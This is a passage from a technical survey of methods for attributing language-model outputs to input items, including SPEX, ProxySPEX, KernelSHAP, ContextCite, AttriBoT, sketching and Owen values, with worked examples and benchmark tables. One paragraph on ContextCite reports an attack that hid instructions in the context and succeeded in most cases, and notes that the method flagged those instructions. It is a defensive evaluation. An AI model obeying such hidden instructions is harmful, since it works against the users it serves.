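1. It runs the model on a structured set of 256 coalitions. Transforming these outputs gives 256 sums, each of which mixes many coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, most of the large ones end up in a sum with no other large one.
2. It changes the 256 coalitions by flipping a chosen set of items, removing those that were present and restoring those that were absent, and runs the model again. A coefficient F(T) changes sign only if T contains an odd number of the flipped items.
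3. After a few dozen such flips, the pattern of sign changes identifies the members of T. SPEX takes the flips from an error-correcting code, a device for recovering messages sent over noisy channels, so it can still identify T when small coefficients disturb the pattern.
4. It subtracts the recovered coefficient from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, and the search repeats until it finds nothing new.

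SPEX does this with three different structured sets. It makes a total of 21,504 model calls for inputs of 12 to 36 items and 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992 items, so the number of calls grows slowly with input length.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on 160 film reviews, with words as items, and on 100 questions from each of two sets that require combining information. HotpotQA asks about several Wikipedia articles, and its items were sentences. DROP asks for operations such as counting and sorting over a paragraph, and its items were words. A small classifier, DistilBERT, scored the reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered the questions. The baselines included single-item methods (LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values) and three interaction indices that list all groups up to a chosen size. The test was how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000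 new random coalitions per input. The measure, R², is the share of the variation in output that the explanation accounts for:

| Input | SPEX | Best single-item method | Best other interaction method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
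| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | too costly |

Interactions clearly matter for these tasks, most of all in short HotpotQA inputs, where including them more than doubles the share of variation explained (R²). Where the other interaction methods could run, SPEX did about as well as the best of them. Its advantage is that it also runs on inputs too long for them, although on DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words it gained only 0.04 over the best single-item method. SHAP did very badly, with an R² below zero in most groups. This is only weak evidence against Shapley values as a way of dividing credit, because they aren't meant to predict outputs on random coalitions.

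For reviews of 128 to 255 words, the functions SPEX fitted had an average of 114 coefficients, fewer than the number of words. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) provides separate evidence for the sparsity assumption. It found that only a small fraction of the interactions in language models were relatively large and the vast majority were close to zero.

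HotpotQA also includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. In one input of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. Across the dataset, SPEX recovered more of the labelled sentences than two other three-way indices. The labels mark the sentences a person would need, but a model could reach the same answer from other evidence.

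Another example tested language models on an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people and pulling the lever would only cause the reader some strain. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which warns about the strain, even though that sentence should make the right answer easier. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy, but only to 20.8 per cent. This check is useful because it tests the explanation on a real deletion.

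Large groups of copies are difficult for any method that samples coalitions containing about half the items. If any one of ten documents is enough to produce the output, a random coalition leaves out all ten only once in 1,024 draws on average, so the output almost never changes. The documents' effect is spread over 1,023 Fourier coefficients of about 0.001 each, whereas SPEX is designed to find a few large interactions.

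### ProxySPEX: fewer calls through hierarchy

Tens of thousands of model calls for one explanation are too many for a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a group of three items has a large coefficient, the pairs and single items inside it tend to have large coefficients too.

They checked this on 20 inputs from film reviews and captioned images. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one item at a time from its group and counted how often the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. This rate was consistently above 80 per cent. They took the coefficients from SPEX fits with an R² above 0.9, so the result depends on SPEX having recovered the structure correctly. Pure redundancy and pure complementarity both fit the assumption, because in each case every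 non-empty subset of K has a coefficient of the same absolute size, 1/2ᵏ.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random coalitions and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree splits on one item and then on another within each branch, so it finds a pair most easily when one member already has an effect alone. ProxySPEX then converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 of the largest keep nearly all the accuracy. A final regression can re-estimate these coefficients if that improves the fit.

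The tests used film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images from the MS-COCO collection, with 60 to 85 image patches and words as items. They compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and the LASSO, a sparse linear surrogate that predicts the output by adding up one number for each item kept. All three methods used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n coalitions, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 items. On average, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than the LASSO. On the reviews and images, it matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model calls. It was only about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on images, because fitting the trees also takes time.

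Butler and colleagues also used the fitted function to search for the r items, for a chosen number r, whose removal should change the output most. They then removed those items from the real input. The sets chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 per cent more than those chosen by the LASSO. This kind of search can find two copies of a fact that each have a leave-one-out score of zero, because it evaluates removing both at once.

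The gain depends on the hierarchy. The trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten random groups of five items, where the smaller groups inside them had no effect. Not every task needs interactions, either. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads, internal components of a language model, that matter for mathematics. A linear method, which ignores interactions, did about as well with 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads as ProxySPEX did with 500 over 96 heads. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original budget in this comparison, and heads are not input items, but the result suggests that a linear method may be enough for finding a few strong components.

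### Shapley Sets: one score for items that belong together

A list of 200 interactions is hard to read. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) instead groups interacting features and gives each group one score. The paper's example is the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where each feature changes from 0 to 1. The Shapley values are 1, 1 and 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to the pair x₂ and x₃, which shows that changing either member of the pair back to 0 lowers the output by 2.

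To form the groups, the method takes one feature and tests it against all the others at once. Two sets A and B interact if

|v(A ∪ B) − v(A) − v(B)| > ε,

where v is measured from the base value and ε is a threshold. If they interact, the method splits B in half and tests each half, until it has isolated the features responsible. This takes on the order of n log n steps. A group's score is then the output with only that group present, minus the base value. When the groups don't interact with one another, these scores equal the Shapley values of a game with the groups as players, and they add up to the total.

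Because the test uses an absolute value, it responds to both redundancy and complementarity. Two posts get a joint score of 1 whether either one is enough or both are needed, so we can use the score to find the evidence but not to tell how it combines.

The search can also fail when items are either present or absent. Suppose an answer needs three documents. The test correctly finds that document 1 interacts with documents 2 and 3 together. After the split, it compares document 1 with document 2 and then with document 3, and finds no interaction either time because the remaining document is absent. All three documents end up in separate groups with a score of zero, although together they produce the whole output. Sivill and Flach's own tests avoid this by drawing random reference values for the features, so an "absent" feature usually still has some effect. With documents, the pair tests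 would have to be repeated with other documents kept in the input.

Sivill and Flach tested Shapley Sets on numerical data, not text. On three artificial functions of seven features, Shapley Sets had zero error and the Shapley value had average errors of 0.34 to 1.14. But they defined the correct answer for each feature as its group's joint value, which the Shapley value could not match because it divides that value among the group's members. On three standard datasets, removing the top-ranked group usually moved the prediction closer to the baseline than removing the top-ranked single feature. That comparison favours groups, since removing one can mean removing several features. Sivill and Flach acknowledge this and that the grouping can depend heavily on ε. If every item interacts with some other, the method may return a single score for the entire input.

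### Matching the score to the purpose

**Deciding what can be deleted.** Leave-one-out scores show whether one item can be deleted, but not whether several can be deleted together. If five items state the same fact, each scores 0, but deleting all five removes the fact. The safe procedure is to delete one item at a time, recomputing the scores after each deletion, or to run the model once with the whole proposed set removed. Shapley values are unsuitable here because deleting an item with a value of 0.2 may change nothing or eliminate the entire effect being measured. Similar wording isn't a reliable guide either. Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, explains that search systems use similarity as a stand-in for redundancy because they can't observe which documents lead to a correct answer. When the model can be run, the interaction between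 two documents directly measures their redundancy for that model.

**Sharing credit among sources.** The Shapley value is the natural choice because of its efficiency and symmetry. *MaxShapley* (2025) adapts it to answers from search systems, where sources both overlap and complete one another. A language model splits the answer into key points, and each source gets a score for how well it supports each point. To value a coalition, or set of sources, the method takes the highest score in the set for each point and adds these up. Two sources that support the same point with scores of 1 and 0.6 receive 0.7 and 0.3, while sources that cover different points keep their full credit. Using the maximum makes exact Shapley values fast to compute, but it gives no extra credit to two sources that establish a point only together. The scores are also corroborative, meaning that they measure support for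 the answer.

Giving each copy an equal share of the credit lets an author gain credit by duplicating a document. If one author supplies a document and another supplies nine copies of it, the second author gets nine tenths of the credit. Treating each author as one item instead gives each of them half.

**Finding evidence that works only together** requires measuring interactions between items. The pairwise index is enough to start with when there are few items, and SPEX or ProxySPEX can propose groups when there are hundreds. A proposed group then needs a direct test, because copies can also produce a large interaction among three or more items. The test is to run the model on the group alone, and then on the group with each member missing in turn. If the output is high for the full group and falls whenever one member is missing, the members work only together in that setting. Removing members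 from the full input could hide this, because a second group may keep the output high.

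## Estimating scores with a limited number of model calls

Exact Shapley values for n items require the model's output on all 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 1,024 model calls for 10 items, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. At ten calls a second, 20 items take 29 hours and 30 items take more than three years. For an arbitrary value function, the exact scores can't be calculated if even one output is missing, because every coalition's output has a nonzero weight in the Shapley formula.

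Knowing the model's formula doesn't always make Shapley values easy to compute either. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) takes v(S) to be the model's average output when the features outside S vary at random. It proves that if the features are independent, computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. Both are easy for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid activations. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which has no known efficient method.

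### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value, but uses a random sample of orders instead of all n! of them:

1. Run the model on the empty input and on the full input, and store both outputs.
2. Draw a random order of the items.
3. Add the items one at a time in that order, run the model after each addition, and record how much the output changes. Each change is one observation for the item just added.
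4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for m orders, and average each item's observations.

Each order needs n − 1 new calls, because the outputs at its two ends, v(∅) and v(N), are already stored. With 20 posts and 100 orders, the total is 100 × 19 + 2 = 1,902 calls. The estimates have no systematic error. The changes within each order sum to exactly v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates do too, however few orders are used.

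The random error depends on how much an item's marginal contribution varies between orders. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of that contribution, the standard error of the estimate from m sampled orders is σᵢ / √m, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. An item that adds the same amount to every coalition has σᵢ = 0, so one order gives its score exactly. In the earlier three-post example, post A adds 0.40 in half of the orders and 0.20 in the other half, so its σ is 0.10 and 100 orders give a standard error of 0.01.

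Scores for redundant items are harder to estimate. Suppose any one of five posts is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. Each post then adds 1 in a fifth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its score is 0.20 and the standard deviation σ of its contribution is 0.40. With 100 orders, the standard error is 0.04, a fifth of the score. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,600 orders, or 30,402 calls for a history of 20 posts. The same calculation applies if the output rises only when all five posts are present.

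### Reporting an interval

Because permutation sampling produces independent observations, it gives an interval at no extra cost. If sᵢ is the standard deviation of item i's m observations, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

φ̂ᵢ ± 1.96 · sᵢ / √m,

where φ̂ᵢ is the estimated score. Suppose one of the five redundant posts happens to come first among them in 22 of 100 orders. Its estimate is 0.22 and its interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.30, which includes the true value of 0.20.

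This formula can fail when an item rarely changes the output. If 50 posts state the same fact, each changes the output in only one order out of 50. With 100 sampled orders, there is a 13 per cent chance that a given post never changes it. All the observations for that post are then zero, and the formula gives an interval of zero width around zero. It is better to say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the item changes the output in at most about 3/m of orders. For 100 orders and an output between 0 and 1, the score could still be as large as 0.03.

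Two further corrections matter when comparing items. With 20 separate 95 per cent intervals, an average of one will miss its true value. Replacing 1.96 with 3.02 gives at least 95 per cent confidence that all 20 are right together. A claim that one item scores higher than another needs its own interval, calculated from the difference between the two items' contributions within each order. In the three-post example, A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.10. Their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.14 if they varied independently, but it is 0.20 because whichever post is added first gets all the credit for their overlap, leaving none for the other.

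Pairing each order with its reverse often reduces the error. A comes before B in one order and after B in the other, so a single pair gives the exact scores of 0.30 and 0.20. A single pair is exact whenever items interact only in pairs. The gain is smaller when items interact in larger groups. For the five redundant posts, an order and its reverse give a standard error of 0.24 per post, against 0.28 for two independent orders. The interval should treat each pair as one observation, since its two orders are not independent.

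A narrow interval means that sampling more orders would give nearly the same score for the same output and the same way of removing items. None of these intervals covers the effect of changing those choices, which define the value function.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper also introduced KernelSHAP, which obtains Shapley values from a regression. It fits a linear surrogate of the form

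g(S) = v(∅) + Σ φᵢ, summed over the items i in S.

The numbers φᵢ are chosen to minimise the weighted squared error

Σ w(s) · [ v(S) − g(S) ]², with w(s) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ),

where s is the size of coalition S and C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The sum leaves out the empty and the full coalition. For those two sizes the formula for w divides by zero, and KernelSHAP treats the weight as infinite, so the surrogate has to match both outputs exactly. The scores therefore sum to v(N) − v(∅).

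The weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 20 items, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.05 and a coalition of ten has a weight of about 0.000001. There are far more coalitions of ten, but their total weight is only 19 per cent of the total for the 20 coalitions of one.

To see why this fit returns Shapley values, consider moving a little credit from item j to item i. The total stays the same, and the surrogate's prediction changes only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. Write such a coalition as T plus i or T plus j, where T contains neither. At the best fit, moving credit in either direction can't reduce the error, and this requires

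φᵢ − φⱼ = the weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over all T,

where the weight of T is w(|T| + 1). Inserting the formula for w gives each T a weight proportional to |T|! (n − |T| − 2)!, so every size of T has the same total weight. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives the same average with the same weights. The regression scores and the Shapley values therefore have the same differences and the same sum, so they are identical.

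The three-post example shows that the surrogate can be inaccurate while its scores are exact. With three items, all six coalitions in the sum have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit gives A, B and C scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0. It predicts 0.40 for post A alone, but the true output is 0.50. It is also wrong by 0.10 for B alone, A with C, and B with C. These errors come from the overlap between A and B, which no linear surrogate can represent.

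Using every coalition saves no model calls, so in practice KernelSHAP samples them. One way is to draw coalitions with probabilities proportional to w(s) and fit an ordinary regression to the results. With 20 items, about 30 per cent of the draws contain one item or 19, and fewer than 3 per cent contain ten. Each output helps to estimate every item's score, whereas each step in permutation sampling helps to estimate only one. However, the standard error has no formula as simple as σᵢ / √m. An analyst can estimate it by repeatedly resampling the coalitions with replacement and refitting the regression, then measuring how much the scores vary.

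### How many calls KernelSHAP needs

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) uses KernelSHAP to compare the documents that a search system ranks highest with the documents that a language model depends on. The method keeps the model's original response fixed and scores each document's effect on the probability of each token in that response. Randl and colleagues report that the approximation degrades substantially when few coalitions are sampled. Their rule of thumb for n documents is to use 10n calls, or all 2ⁿ coalitions if that is fewer. Ten documents then take 100 calls instead of 1,024. With five documents, the rule covers all 32 coalitions, so the values are exact.

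A test of the approximation used 200 questions from MS MARCO, a set of questions with web passages, with five passages per question so that exact Shapley values could also be computed. Refitting the regression many times on random subsets of the coalitions already run and averaging the results takes no further model calls. With 20 coalitions and at least 40 refits, the averaged scores were significantly closer to the exact values than those from a single fit. Averaging refits and also pairing each coalition with its complement, the items it leaves out, gave the closest scores overall. However, the scores that varied least between repeated runs came from a single fit to paired coalitions, so agreement between runs is not enough to show that an estimate is accurate.

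Twenty coalitions are more than 60 per cent of the 32 possible with five documents. With ten documents, the number in the study's main experiments, the rule of ten calls per document covers only about 10 per cent of the possible coalitions. The test is therefore stronger evidence that small samples are risky than that ten calls per document are enough. In permutation sampling, ten calls per item allow about ten orders, which gives a standard error of 0.13 on a score of 0.20 for the five redundant posts.

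### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also fits a linear surrogate, but it is designed for inputs with many more items than model calls. Its steps are:

1. Generate a response from the full context and keep it fixed.
2. Draw a random set of sentences to keep, tossing a fair coin for each sentence.
3. Delete the other sentences and compute the probability p that the model would produce the original response.
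4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of ablations, then fit a linear surrogate to the log-odds. Its weights are the scores.

Measuring the probability of an existing response is faster than generating a new one, because the model can process all of the response's tokens in one pass. To score one sentence of the response, the method uses the probability of that sentence given the context and the preceding part of the response.

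In the paper's main example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite uses 32 ablations. An ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 outputs, so ContextCite uses the LASSO, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so the fit works if only a few sentences matter. In this example, two sentences accounted for most of the response's probability, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

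Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this sparsity assumption on summaries of news articles and on questions about Wikipedia articles. They counted a source sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the statement they were explaining by a factor of at least two. Often only a few sentences were relevant, even in long contexts. The test may undercount relevant sentences because it removes one at a time and so misses those whose facts are repeated elsewhere in the context.

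The main evaluation of ContextCite used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets and two language models, with 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations. The average context had between 32 and 166 sentences, depending on the dataset. Even with 32 ablations, ContextCite predicted the effect of removing sentences as well as or better than leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, and more ablations could improve it further. Attention weights came close to ContextCite for the Llama model but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, so they are an unreliable substitute.

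The scores also helped find malicious text. In one test, an attack that hid instructions in the context succeeded in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite gave the hidden instructions the highest score in 90 of those 91. This test favours the method because one item controls the response and no other item repeats it.

### How ContextCite's weights differ from Shapley values

KernelSHAP and ContextCite both report the weights of a linear surrogate, but they fit it to differently weighted coalitions. ContextCite includes or drops each item by a fair coin toss, so all coalitions are equally likely. Without the penalty, and with enough ablations, the weight of item i is the Banzhaf value of the log-odds, which is the average log-odds when i is present minus the average when it is absent.

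The penalty pulls the scores towards zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a penalty setting of 0.01 in a standard software library. In the limit of many ablations, this moves each Banzhaf value 0.04 towards zero, and any value within 0.04 of zero becomes exactly zero. This is a small change in log-odds. With only a few dozen ablations, the effect is less predictable, and a score of zero may only mean that the sample contained too little evidence about the item.

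Suppose five sentences state the same fact, and any one of them is enough to raise the log-odds of the response from −4 to 4. Each has a Shapley value of 1.6, and the five values sum to the full rise of 8. Each has a Banzhaf value of 8/16 = 0.5, and these sum to 2.5. Banzhaf values therefore can't serve as shares of the total effect.

In the same example, a random ablation removes all five sentences once in 32 draws on average, so there is a 36 per cent chance that 32 ablations never do so. The log-odds then stay at 4 in every run, and all five sentences score zero although together they determine the response. More ablations solve the problem, but each further copy of the fact doubles the number needed.

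### Leave-one-out scores for long inputs

Leave-one-out scores need only n + 1 calls, but this still takes a lot of compute when the input has hundreds of sentences and each call processes nearly all of them. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce the compute. It scores a sentence by how much the log-probability of the original response drops when that sentence is removed.

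The safest way to save computation is to reuse stored results. In most language models, deleting a sentence changes the intermediate results only for the text after it. If the 60th of 100 sentences is removed, the model can reuse the results for the first 59 from the full run. Over all the removals, this saves about half of the computation and leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding.

Removing whole paragraphs before single sentences also reduces the computation. Suppose an article has ten paragraphs of ten equally long sentences. Scoring every sentence directly takes 100 runs on 99 sentences each, so the model processes 9,900 sentences. The hierarchical method first removes each paragraph in turn, which takes ten runs on 90 sentences each. It then joins the two highest-scoring paragraphs into a short text and scores their 20 sentences within it, which takes 20 runs on 19 sentences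 each. The model processes 1,280 sentences in total, nearly eight times fewer.

This method relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on questions from HotpotQA. Even when the two match, the method can discard important sentences, because a paragraph whose sentences have opposite effects may have a total close to zero. Shortening the text can also change the scores. If two paragraphs state the same fact and the method keeps only one of them, a sentence with a true leave-one-out score of zero can get a high score in the shortened text.

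AttriBoT can also replace the model with a smaller one from the same family. The large model writes the response, and the small model measures how the probability of that response changes when sentences are removed. Running an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a ninth of the compute of running a 70-billion-parameter model. On HotpotQA, the small models' scores correlated highly with the large model's. The scores can still differ, because the large model may know a fact from its training that a small one has to read in the context. The small model's score for the sentence containing that fact would then be too high.

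A more cautious version uses the small model only to discard sources and then scores the rest with the large one. When the small model kept half of the sources, that half included 90 per cent of the important ones. Combining these methods made attribution more than 300 times faster in some settings. At that speed, scoring a response takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues found that the combined methods matched the large model's leave-one-out scores more closely than earlier attribution methods did. The evaluation mainly tests whether a method finds the few highest-scoring sources, so it provides less evidence about the accuracy of small scores.

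### Sketching: a number of calls that does not grow with n

AttriBoT reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out but doesn't guarantee a limit on the error. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that does, under an assumption about the model called stability. The number of model calls it needs depends on the required accuracy, not on the number of items.

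The method requires a way to remove an item by degrees. Each item gets a number wᵢ between 0 and 1, and every attention layer multiplies the item's share of attention by 1 − wᵢ before rescaling the shares to sum to one. The item is fully present when wᵢ is 0 and masked when wᵢ is 1, and the other items keep their positions. Let f(w) be the model's output for the n numbers w. A leave-one-out calculation for item i uses f(w) with wᵢ set to 1 and all the others set to 0.

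One pass of backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, gives the slope of f with respect to every wᵢ at once. The slope predicts the effect of weakening an item slightly, but removing it completely may have a quite different effect. A Taylor series adds the missing corrections:

f(w) = f(0) + Σ Tᵢ wᵢ + Σ Tᵢⱼ wᵢ wⱼ + Σ Tᵢⱼₖ wᵢ wⱼ wₖ + …

When only item i is removed, this becomes f(0) + Tᵢ + Tᵢᵢ + Tᵢᵢᵢ + …, so the algorithm needs only the coefficients whose indices are all the same. Computing all the coefficients to find them would be far too expensive, because there are nʳ of degree r. The algorithm estimates them as follows:

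1. It computes f(0) and all the slopes Tᵢ exactly.
2. It draws a random number gⱼ for each item and computes how the gradient changes as the settings move in that direction. At degree two, this gives the sum over j of Tᵢⱼ gⱼ for every item i.
3. It multiplies this sum by the complex conjugate of gᵢ. (The gⱼ are complex numbers, which the higher degrees require.) Averaged over many random directions, the terms for other items cancel and Tᵢᵢ remains. Similar products give the higher degrees.
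4. It uses the same runs to estimate which items have the noisiest results, and measures those items directly by removing them.

Steps 2 and 3 are called sketching because each run returns a random summary of the coefficients. The estimates can be extreme, so the algorithm discards the largest and smallest before averaging the rest.

### What stability requires

The stability assumption limits the size of the coefficients. For every B > 0 and every degree r ≥ 1,

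‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ,

where ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all coefficients of degree r, and α(B) is a bound that depends on the model and the input. The guarantee uses B = 4, so the coefficients have to shrink at least as fast as 1/4ʳ. The algorithm can then stop after a few degrees. The assumption also limits the combined noise across all items, so only a limited number can have very noisy estimates, however long the input is. Step 4 measures those directly, which is why the number of calls doesn't grow with n.

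For a fixed probability of failure, the algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out outputs to within ε · α(4) using on the order of

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

calls, or n calls if that is fewer. Halving ε slightly more than doubles the calls. An adaptation of an earlier sketching method would need on the order of log(n) / ε², apart from smaller factors.

The guarantee is only useful if α(4) stays moderate as inputs get longer. If 10,000 tokens each had a slope of 0.1, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes would be 10, and α(4) would have to be at least 40. An ε of 0.01 would then allow an error of 0.4, four times each slope. Assuming stability therefore partly means assuming that an input doesn't contain very many items with sizeable effects.

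The constant factors are also large. With the settings in the proof, an ε of 1/16 and a 1 per cent chance of failure require about 19,500 calls, so sketching uses fewer calls than direct removal only when the input has more than about 19,500 items. Each sketching call takes more computation than an ordinary one, because it calculates gradients and their higher derivatives. Smaller settings may work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

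Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor if it uses only the model's outputs, gradients and changes in the gradient along chosen directions. Their proof uses outputs of the form f(w) = Σ Aᵢⱼ wᵢ wⱼ, where A is a table of random numbers. The leave-one-out outputs are then the diagonal entries Aᵢᵢ. Each call gives only certain sums across the table, and after too few calls, at least half of the diagonal entries remain too uncertain to estimate accurately. The result doesn't rule out a faster algorithm that uses the internal structure of a particular model.

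In a small experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, 12 short invented news items and asked what colour a new coating turns when heated. Only the seventh item contained the answer, and removing it reduced the response's log-probability the most. Because the seventh item also had the steepest slope, they measured it directly and sketched the other 11, using eight sketches in each of 128 trials. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four degrees, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those of the earlier sketching method.

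The sketching paper calls its experiments "extremely minimal" and notes that with 12 items direct removal may be faster. A single prompt can't show whether α(4) stays moderate in a context of thousands of tokens, where the method would be most useful. The reported decline also applies only with the seventh item kept in the prompt, so the test gives little evidence about stability when the decisive item is among those being sketched. Sketching has the stronger theory, but AttriBoT currently has much stronger practical evidence, from models with about 70 billion parameters.

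### Comparing the methods

The choice of method depends on access to the model as well as the number of calls. If an interface returns only text, it can't support ContextCite and AttriBoT, which need the probability of a fixed response, or sketching, which needs the model's gradients. Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and direct leave-one-out still work if there is a rule for turning each new answer into a number.

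| Method | Model calls for n items | Access needed | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration | 2ⁿ | output for any coalition | Shapley values, exactly |
| Permutation sampling, m orders | m(n − 1) + 2 | output for any coalition | Shapley values |
| KernelSHAP | chosen by the user; 10n in Randl and colleagues' rule | output for any coalition | Shapley values |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in the main tests | probability of a fixed response | Banzhaf values of the log-odds, pulled towards zero |
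| Direct leave-one-out | n + 1 | output with each item removed | leave-one-out scores, exactly |
| AttriBoT, stored computation only | n + 1, at about half the cost | the model's stored intermediate results | leave-one-out scores, exactly |
| AttriBoT, paragraphs first | one per paragraph, then one per sentence kept | probability of a fixed response | leave-one-out scores, approximately |
| AttriBoT, smaller model | n + 1 calls to the smaller model | a smaller model from the same family | the smaller model's leave-one-out scores |
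| Sketching | order of √(log(1/ε)) / ε, at most n | gradients, higher derivatives and attention masks | leave-one-out scores under masking |

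## Using order, grouping and sparsity when there are hundreds of items

For a history of 300 posts, permutation sampling with 100 orders takes 29,902 model calls, and most of them may go to posts that barely affect the output. An analyst who knows something about the input's structure can use fewer calls. For example, old posts may matter little, sentences belong to documents, and a few items may carry nearly all the evidence. Each shortcut based on this structure relies on an assumption that fails for some inputs.

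### Merging old events

TimeSHAP, the method that Bento and colleagues tested on bank-account events, assumes that events far in the past have little effect on the current prediction. It merges them into one player and uses KernelSHAP to score that player alongside the recent events. A loop decides where the old events end:

1. Cut the sequence just before the latest event, so that the older block contains everything else.
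2. Treat the two blocks as two players and compute the older block's exact Shapley value, w = ½ [v(old) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(N) − v(recent)].
3. If the absolute value of w is below a tolerance η, stop and merge the older block.
4. Otherwise, move the cut back by one event and return to step 2.

Since v(∅) and v(N) stay the same throughout, each cut needs only two new model calls.

Bento and colleagues ran the loop on 1,000 sequences that their model had flagged as fraud. With a tolerance of 0.025, the median length fell from 138.5 events to 14. Their budget of 32,000 coalitions was enough for exact Shapley values with up to about 15 players, so the share of sequences with exact scores rose from 10 to 58 per cent. Pruning also made the scores more stable. Their standard deviation over ten runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times the mean, which is still large. The longest sequence shrank only from 2,187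 events to 1,130.

The merged events share one score, so the analyst can't tell their effects apart. Opposite effects within the block may also cancel. Suppose the second event in a history always raises the output by 0.3, the third always lowers it by 0.3, and the other old events have no effect. Any older block containing both the second and third events has a value of zero, so the loop stops before it reaches the cut between them, where the older block would have a value of 0.3.

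The two halves of w can also cancel. An old password change might raise the fraud score by 0.2 on its own but lower it by 0.2 when the recent events are present, because the password change explains a login from a new phone. The password change then has a value of zero, although it changes the score in both settings.

The analyst can detect both problems with little computation. The loop already computes both halves of w, so the analyst can require each to be small. Running the loop back to the first event, at two calls per event, would show the older block's value moving away from zero and back. Bento and colleagues plotted this value for two sequences, of 47 and 286 events, and in both it fell steeply as the cut moved back.

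A fixed cut-off would be riskier than the loop. Events more than five steps back contributed almost nothing on average across the flagged sequences, but a significant number of sequences had an important event between five and twenty steps back.

TimeSHAP applies a similar shortcut to the features inside each event. An example with 60 events and 10 features has 600 values to score. The method merges the 53 oldest events, then finds two important events and three important features. It scores each of the six values where these cross and puts everything else into seven groups, which leaves 13 players. This assumes that an important value belongs to both an important event and an important feature. It can miss a value when another value in the same event cancels its effect.

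### Scoring documents before words

Text has a hierarchy of documents, sentences and words. In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to players who belong to groups, and this extension suits such a hierarchy. To compute the Owen value of a sentence, draw a random order of the documents and a random order of the sentences within each one. All the sentences of one document join before the next document starts. The sentence's score is its average marginal contribution over these nested orders:

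ψᵢ = average of [ v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T) ],

where Q contains every sentence of the documents that joined earlier, and T contains the sentences of i's own document that joined before i.

When a sentence is scored, every other document is either complete or absent, so with ten documents of ten sentences each, a sentence can join 2⁹ × 2⁹ = 262,144 coalitions instead of 2⁹⁹. The scores of a document's sentences add up to the Shapley value the document would have if documents were the items.

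Owen values can differ from Shapley values even when both are computed exactly. In the earlier example where an output needs three sentences, two of them in the same post, each sentence has a Shapley value of 1/3. The Owen values are 1/4 for each of the two sentences that share a post and 1/2 for the third. Owen values therefore depend on how the sentences are grouped, and a change as small as moving a paragraph break can change them if the groups are paragraphs.

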